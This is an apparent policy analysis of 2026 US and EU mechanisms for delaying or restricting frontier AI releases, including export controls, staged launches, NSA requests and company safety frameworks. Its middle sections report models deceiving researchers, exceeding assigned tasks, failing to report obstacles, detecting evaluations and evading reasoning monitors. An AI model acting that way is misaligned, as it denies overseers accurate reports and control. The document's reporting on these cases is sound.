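An earlier version of the bill, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. On 30 July 2026, Freshfields reported that the current version was still awaiting a Senate vote and might pass as part of the annual defence bill. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

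A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the renting of chips in another way. Companies need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule controls what the chips are used for, so BIS does not have to claim that renting out computing power is an export. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) mentions chips and servers but not access to hosted models.

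### Legion's lawsuit and the undecided points

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* could have tested these arguments in court. Legion makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and its Canadian developers work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA, according to MLex's summary of the complaint in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

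Legion's best argument was that hosted access is not a release of the model. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials. This argument was weaker because that protection comes from the emergency-powers act, and Lutnick had cited ECRA instead. Since the developers were in Canada, the court could have ruled for Legion without deciding how the deemed-export rule applies to foreigners in the United States.

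Anthropic did not join the lawsuit, which ended without a ruling on the order. Spencer Fane quoted Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The department never conceded that using a hosted model is not an export. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to "export" Mythos 5 to the listed organisations, including through deemed exports. He used similar terms when he withdrew the remaining controls four days later. Both times, his wording implied that giving someone access to the models had already counted as an export.

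Because Lutnick withdrew the order and Legion dropped its case, no court has decided:

- whether a model, as distinct from its weights, is "technology" under the EAR;
- whether answering a prompt releases the model, or releases controlled technology in the answer;
- whether a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries can support a ban on all foreigners;
- whether the department can use its interim-control power in a private letter without identifying the controlled items that the model helps to make or use.

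Companies therefore cannot tell how far the department's theory extends. Mayer Brown says that, on a broad reading, a company might need licences to sell AI services to foreigners or to employ them to work on AI infrastructure. On a narrower reading, BIS was concerned only with models that can produce offensive cyber tools.

It is also unclear how dangerous a model must be before BIS can act. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests. Under the first, BIS could act only if a model gave an adversary abilities it could not get elsewhere. That test would probably have cleared Anthropic in June if, as the company reported, other public models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Under the second, BIS could act whenever a model had a sensitive ability, as nearly every frontier model does. Hoefer thinks there is a serious case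 for the second, stricter test, because a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act only after the ability has spread. He adds that it is easier to administer, since officials would not have to track what every other model can do.

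## The US request to stagger GPT-5.6 and the requests that followed

If a company agrees to the government's request, the government does not need to win the argument about exports. In late June 2026, less than two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved customers. OpenAI agreed, opening a limited preview on 26 June and releasing the model to the public on 9 July. Journalists have since reported similar requests about who may test new models and about the research that companies may do.

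### The request

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, and the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request jointly, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed GPT-5.6 on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

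Axios' source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that the administration was intervening more heavily in general. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its internal rules.

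The restriction also covered the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra's performance was competitive with GPT-5.5's, which was already public. If that is also true for hacking, withholding Terra denied attackers very little. However, OpenAI also reported that all three versions became much better at cyber tasks when given more time to reason, so officials had some grounds for including Terra and Luna.

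OpenAI had expected that it might have to stage the release, but not that the government would approve each customer or allow only about 20 at launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the company had been showing the model to the government for a month, and that Altman had met White House officials in early June. The limited launch was in addition to this month of previews, which was already about as long as the voluntary review in the June executive order that agencies had not yet set up.

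### Approval "customer by customer"

Altman told staff in a 25 June memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. OpenAI said it sent names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI's public statement was milder, describing a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Officials can exclude a customer they dislike only if the company needs their approval. Altman's memo is probably the better evidence, since he was telling employees how the launch would work, and Axios also reported that the government had approved the participants.

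The chosen customers could use GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they could also use it through Amazon's Bedrock platform. Some people who had tested the model earlier lost access, including Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat. He wrote that he "quickly started to go insane without it", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

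OpenAI publicly objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. Altman had told staff he hoped for general release a "couple of weeks later", and it came at about that time.

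During those 13 days CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman later said the company had made "many changes" after talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but Smillie (2026) notes in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman did not say what they were. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much safer the delay made GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch, so it might have made some of the changes anyway.

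OpenAI lost some ground to its main competitor because of the delay, as Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, eight days before GPT-5.6 came out. Investors worried more about the precedent. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's new role "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), since investors may value a laboratory less if officials can delay its best product. Axios also cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those evaluations are right, the delay kept GPT-5.6 from ordinary American businesses while foreign attackers had comparable systems.

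### Whether OpenAI needed permission

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official objected in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, saying, "No such permission is required or granted", and adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to launch a model. But according to Smillie, OpenAI itself had said that government leaders had given it a green light.

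The official's statement was legally correct, because the June order disclaims any power to license models and nobody has reported a separate order to OpenAI. But it is hard to accept as a description of events, because officials' agreement works as permission if a company waits for it before launching. OpenAI gave up its planned launch because the government asked. Altman wrote on X that GPT-5.6 was launching "in limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on", in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. OpenAI announced a new date once the extra testing and meetings were over.

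### Who gets the next model

OpenAI hoped the arrangement would be temporary. On 17 July CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were taking over decisions about which customers would get early access to future models. One of its two sources said that GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use those models, a job the executive order had not given it. The White House again called participation voluntary.

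By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both accepting applications from a wider range of security teams, so CNBC's doubts about the future of Project Glasswing and Daybreak after the change proved exaggerated. It remains unclear how much say officials have over who gets in. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the government's trusted-partner programme as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America, and found that outsiders did not understand it. A business on the list can use a better model before its competitors, so an unexplained choice of members can do harm even if the model becomes public a few weeks later.

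OpenAI also released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in phases, starting on 3 September, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the first users were selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers. This resembles the GPT-5.6 preview, but OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful, which could explain the phased launch without any request from Washington. It had paused the model a month earlier after the model triggered the company's safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, and it had published a plan for opening the model's hacking functions in stages.

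Officials may have intervened in other releases without the public knowing. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. It said the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. It did not name the models, which may include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, so it does not establish that officials delayed any particular launch in the autumn. It does suggest that the GPT-5.6 case may be unusual mainly because OpenAI discussed it publicly.

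### New models and the British testers

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until the United States had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

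The testers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos Preview in the spring and tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

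The security argument has some force. A model that can break into American systems is more dangerous before their owners have repaired them, and each additional organisation with access is another possible source of a leak. But it is strange to apply this argument first to a testing institute. The British testers look for weaknesses in a model and its safeguards, and they may find some that American reviewers miss. If they have to wait for an American review, a developer must either launch later or launch with less outside testing. The blunter reason, that the American government should come first, has nothing to do with safety.

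*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get access to the new models. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. The White House may not have caused the earlier refusal, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole change to its request.

### The NSA and research on encryption

On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secret. The agency also wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The request concerned research rather than a release. According to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA had made the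 request some weeks earlier.

Anthropic and OpenAI responded in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. The statement neither mentioned a request to pause nor announced a pause.

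The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. Those steps address one of the fears VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials, that China could steal the work and use it. But the companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like an indirect argument against a pause.

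A pause in research could still affect releases. The companies said they test a model's cryptographic abilities before releasing it. If they stopped, they would have to release the next model knowing less about it or wait until the tests could resume.

Exactly what the NSA asked for is still unclear. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was uncertain whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

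However, secrecy is easier to defend here than in the GPT-5.6 case. If the government publicly ordered a stop to work on a particular encryption method, every hostile intelligence service would know where to look. Faisal reports that the week's warnings about AI and encryption had already unsettled cryptocurrency markets. VandeHei, who is otherwise puzzled by the administration's secrecy, considered the cooperation on encryption "smart, proactive thinking". The private talks gave the NSA time to prepare a public warning and instructions for replacing vulnerable encryption, which all three of the companies he describes welcomed.

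### Why companies agree

OpenAI could lawfully have refused to limit GPT-5.6. The most obvious reason it didn't is that the Commerce Department had just shut down the best products of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Insurance Journal (2026) noted on 15 June that the shutdown order threatened to set a precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta. Nobody has reported that an official threatened OpenAI directly, but a threat was unnecessary because the company could see what had happened to Anthropic.

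OpenAI's public launch slipped by 13 days, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 18. Counting only those days, complying was the better choice only if refusal carried more than about a 70% chance of an 18-day shutdown. But Altman had to decide while Fable 5 was still offline and nobody knew when it would return. A shutdown also does more damage than a late launch, because it takes away a product that customers have begun to rely on. Lutnick had also threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties.

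OpenAI had signed a contract to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems the day after Anthropic got into trouble for trying to negotiate its own contract, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI was also helping officials write the rules for future reviews, and it could have lost that influence in a public fight. The largest AI startups were preparing to go public, which made a dispute with the government more expensive, though Altman said in July that he did not know whether OpenAI would do so in 2026.

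Fear and self-interest are only part of the explanation. OpenAI had already restricted its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to vetted defenders, so it accepted that some abilities should reach trusted users first. Altman said he thought government testing was good if officials did it well, and he called their technical skills "impressive". In the encryption case, the companies went to the government themselves. A company may also want officials to share the blame if a risky launch goes wrong.

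The White House can correctly say that the companies agreed, but their agreement is weak evidence that they were free to refuse. Stronger evidence would be a developer that declined a request and launched on schedule without repercussions, but no such case is publicly known.

### Losses without a written decision

Legion LegalTech could sue over Lutnick's letter to Anthropic because the letter named the models, cited legal provisions and came from an identifiable official. A business that failed to get into the GPT-5.6 preview had much less basis for a suit. OpenAI could tell it that the government had not approved its name, and the government could reply that the decision was entirely OpenAI's. American courts generally review an agency's final decisions, and officials who have only made a request can say they made no such decision.

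OpenAI itself was in a slightly better position, since it could have refused and then challenged any order that followed, though it would have been subject to the order first. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear an informal system with no published criteria and no appeal could allow discrimination. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told them that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power".

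Without written reasons, other companies cannot learn from the case either. Altman expected OpenAI's next release to go more smoothly because "we understand it and know how to go with it better". A smaller developer with its first Mythos-class model lacks that knowledge. It doesn't know which of the "many changes" officials cared about, and would have to negotiate from the beginning. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

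Informal control also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model but allows the release of one from a competitor in which his family has invested. It also fears that officials could secretly make a model's release conditional on changes to what it will say about politics. There is no evidence that either happened with GPT-5.6, but since nobody has published the changes OpenAI made, outsiders have to rely on what the company and the government say.

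Lutnick's letter to Anthropic shows that a written decision can still be a poor one, since it set no risk threshold and was more disruptive than the request to OpenAI. A request can be narrow, and officials can withdraw it in an afternoon. They could keep most of that flexibility and still write down what they asked for, why, and when the restriction would end, then publish the document after the model's release. In the GPT-5.6 case, this would have had almost no downside, because OpenAI announced the restriction on the first day.

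## OpenAI's shelved model and Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies also hold models back without a government request. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did badly in the company's alignment tests. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, more than twice as long as the Commerce Department's order kept Fable 5 offline. In April, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because people might misuse it, but the two later decisions had more to do with how the models themselves might behave and whether somebody might steal them.

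### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on the weeks-old GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, in internal testing the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a similar account in the New York Times.

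OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The wording suggests a narrow miss, which is hard to reconcile with reports of deception. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, explained the decision, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Under OpenAI's published rules, its leadership decides on releases after hearing from an internal safety group.

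These faults matter more in a model that works alone for long periods, because people check fewer of its steps. OpenAI had already warned in its plan for GPT-6 Astra that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could do damage even if no user had bad intentions. That danger also exists inside the company before release.

On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. This requirement would apply earlier than the test that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which came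 after the model had been trained.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra passed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI reduced these omissions substantially by adding instructions to Codex, its coding tool.

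The results suggest that OpenAI was willing to release a model that behaved roughly as well as the one already on sale. Matching the existing model's behaviour is a reasonable minimum, but a more capable model can do more harm at the same rate of misbehaviour.

The system card, the safety report that accompanies the release, also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does with customers, so GPT-6.2 Astra's pass is weaker evidence than GPT-6.1 Astra's failure.

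### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Some news reports, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), called it a delayed release. The mistake is understandable because Amodei also disclosed a separate pause in releases. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) correctly described it as a delay in training.

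| What Anthropic held back | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next generation | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress |
| General release of new frontier models | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Use of a newly trained frontier model in research to improve its successors | 14 days pass |

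Amodei said Anthropic delayed the training to better protect the new model's weights and to improve the model's alignment. Until training starts, there are no weights to steal while the company improves its defences. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

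Amodei wrote that no particular incident caused the delay. But incidents had led Anthropic to pause some training in the summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents that came to light in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

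Anthropic disclosed that pause around the beginning of September. In mid-August, when OpenAI announced its own pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The dates suggest that some of Anthropic's training may already have been on hold at the time.

The condition for ending the winter delay is looser than the summer's exit criteria. Anthropic can extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", and the company will be the judge of that. A published target, such as a type of attack that the security team must be able to stop, would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic had met its goal.

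### What the delay costs Anthropic

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, the next model may come out less than six weeks late. Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (cited in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

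Moving staff may slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay itself. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment and security work. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These people would otherwise be building the next model, and Anthropic cannot easily make up for their lost time with a faster training run.

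Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on the Nasdaq that month, rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the six-week delay to cost the company much. It does not prove that they liked the delay, since rumours about Anthropic's encryption research were circulating at the same time.

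### The companies' written rules

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up entirely new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently" minimised the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The rule for Critical models became relevant in August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

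OpenAI staff write one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews both and advises whether the model is safe enough to release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, so the group cannot stop a release by itself. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

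OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the exception still allows the least careful developer's release to lower OpenAI's standard.

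The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, tied sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels to particular abilities and committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* describes the change in its headline as a choice to race rather than delay risky AI.

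The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, which the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve. Anthropic still says it would delay development if it were leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The policy would not require Anthropic to stop if a rival were ahead.

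Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This has some merit, since a lone pause doesn't stop other developers. But competitors were already a threat when Anthropic made its original promise, and a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic's rewrite of the promise is the clearest case of a leading company weakening a commitment as competition increased.

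No published threshold automatically triggered either of this autumn's decisions. OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. Anthropic presented its delay as a voluntary step towards rules it wants for everyone. The companies can be more cautious than their policies require, but another chief executive, or the same one in a worse year for the company, could decide differently without breaking any rule.

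California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they may change it if they publish the new version with their reasons. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The company said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI could probably abandon those practices without breaking the law.

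### METR's review and the embedded evaluators

A company's rules depend on its own estimate of the risk. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined one such estimate in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

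That makes the conclusion less reassuring for the next generation, because more capable models would remove the main reason for that conclusion. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic listed informal monitoring by staff and automatic "offline" monitoring of its coding tool among its protections. Offline monitoring examines a model's actions afterwards, so it can reveal harmful actions but not block them.

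To its credit, Anthropic let METR see non-public material and accepted harsh criticism in public. On 15 October it had gone further, giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Johnson also names SecureBio and Accenture as embedded evaluators. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights than METR.

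OpenAI followed in mid-November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters most just before a launch, when a critical report could still affect the launch decision.

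The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them. Still, staff inside a company can see incidents and internal disagreements that would never appear in a finished report, which makes it riskier for the company to overstate its safeguards.

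The US government has begun to encourage such arrangements. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a nonbinding agreement with frontier developers, calls for steps like Anthropic's across the industry, Amodei writes. On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. One goal was to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Semafor's report in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines make missed promises easier to notice, but companies face no legal consequences for missing them.

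### The case for letting companies decide

The companies' best argument is that they know their models best and can act fastest. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra's test results before the public knew about the problem, and it could act without a law against deceptive models. The federal review might not have caught the problem, because the June order's benchmark measures only hacking. Anthropic stopped its next model before pretraining began, when American officials had no model to test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards at each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

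But a company that knows a model is dangerous also knows how much money it will lose by waiting. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei first called for the industry to slow down in September, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, and asks why the industry should then regulate itself. METR's review also weakens the case for relying on a company's superior knowledge. Anthropic certainly knows more about Claude than anyone else, but it may still not know enough to tell whether Claude is safe.

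Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough either, and his essay asks Congress for binding rules. In the meantime he relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts a good practice and competitors copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice afterward.

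Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but considers the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate". He argues that Anthropic also pulls its competitors into a race towards superintelligence, and that this is a poor trade for somewhat better safety practices. There is evidence for both effects. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors about a month after Anthropic did, as Amodei's theory predicts. But in February, Anthropic had cited its competitors as a reason to drop its promise to pause.

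## European powers to restrict or withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, tell a developer to restrict a frontier model or take it off the European market. The Act does not require approval before a launch, and by early December 2026 the Commission had announced no restriction, withdrawal or fine against a model developer. The European regulators that have stopped or delayed AI services are privacy regulators acting under an older law.

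### Which models carry systemic risk

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, this group includes models with "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

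A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight in use for each training token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By that estimate, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, so the presumption would not have applied to one of the best open-weight models of its time. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

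Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A company planning a very large training run knows in advance that its model will meet the condition, so the Commission can learn of the model well before its launch. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

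### Duties before launch, but no approval

The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The risks include chemical and biological weapons and loss of human control as well as hacking, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These risks are much broader than the single measure in the American executive order.

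The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Most of the relevant developers have signed.

Signatories must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before they place a model on the market. The report describes the model and how the developer assessed and addressed its systemic risks (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). Staged access can count as a measure that reduces risk, so a limited preview like the one for GPT-5.6 could help a company comply. After launch, signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five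 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The AI Office does not have to approve the notification or the report, and the developer can launch without waiting for a reply. The voluntary American review can delay a launch longer than the compulsory European procedure does. The advantage of the European procedure is that if something goes wrong, officials should already have the developer's account of the risks, and can penalise a developer that neglected them.

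### What the open-source exemption covers

The Act's exemption for open-source models is narrow. Article 53 frees their developers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from supplying documentation to companies that build the model into their own products. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a European representative. All open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

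To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission adds that the developer may not charge for the model. Many open-weight releases would not qualify, for instance because their licences forbid certain uses.

An open model with systemic risk loses the exemption entirely. The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and are transparent by nature, which makes some of the paperwork unnecessary. That reasoning does not extend to the duties for systemic risk, because publishing a model's weights for inspection doesn't make it less able to write an exploit. The developer of a frontier open-weight model therefore has the same duties as OpenAI or Anthropic to test the model and reduce its risks.

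### The steps up to a recall

According to the European Commission, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. The first formal step is a request for documents or information under Article 91.

If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets them evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do so. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which contains the procedural rules, allows them to demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model. They can ask for everything the developer's employees can see, and can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what they tested. These powers are stronger than those of CAISI in the United States, where testers get the access a developer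 has agreed to give.

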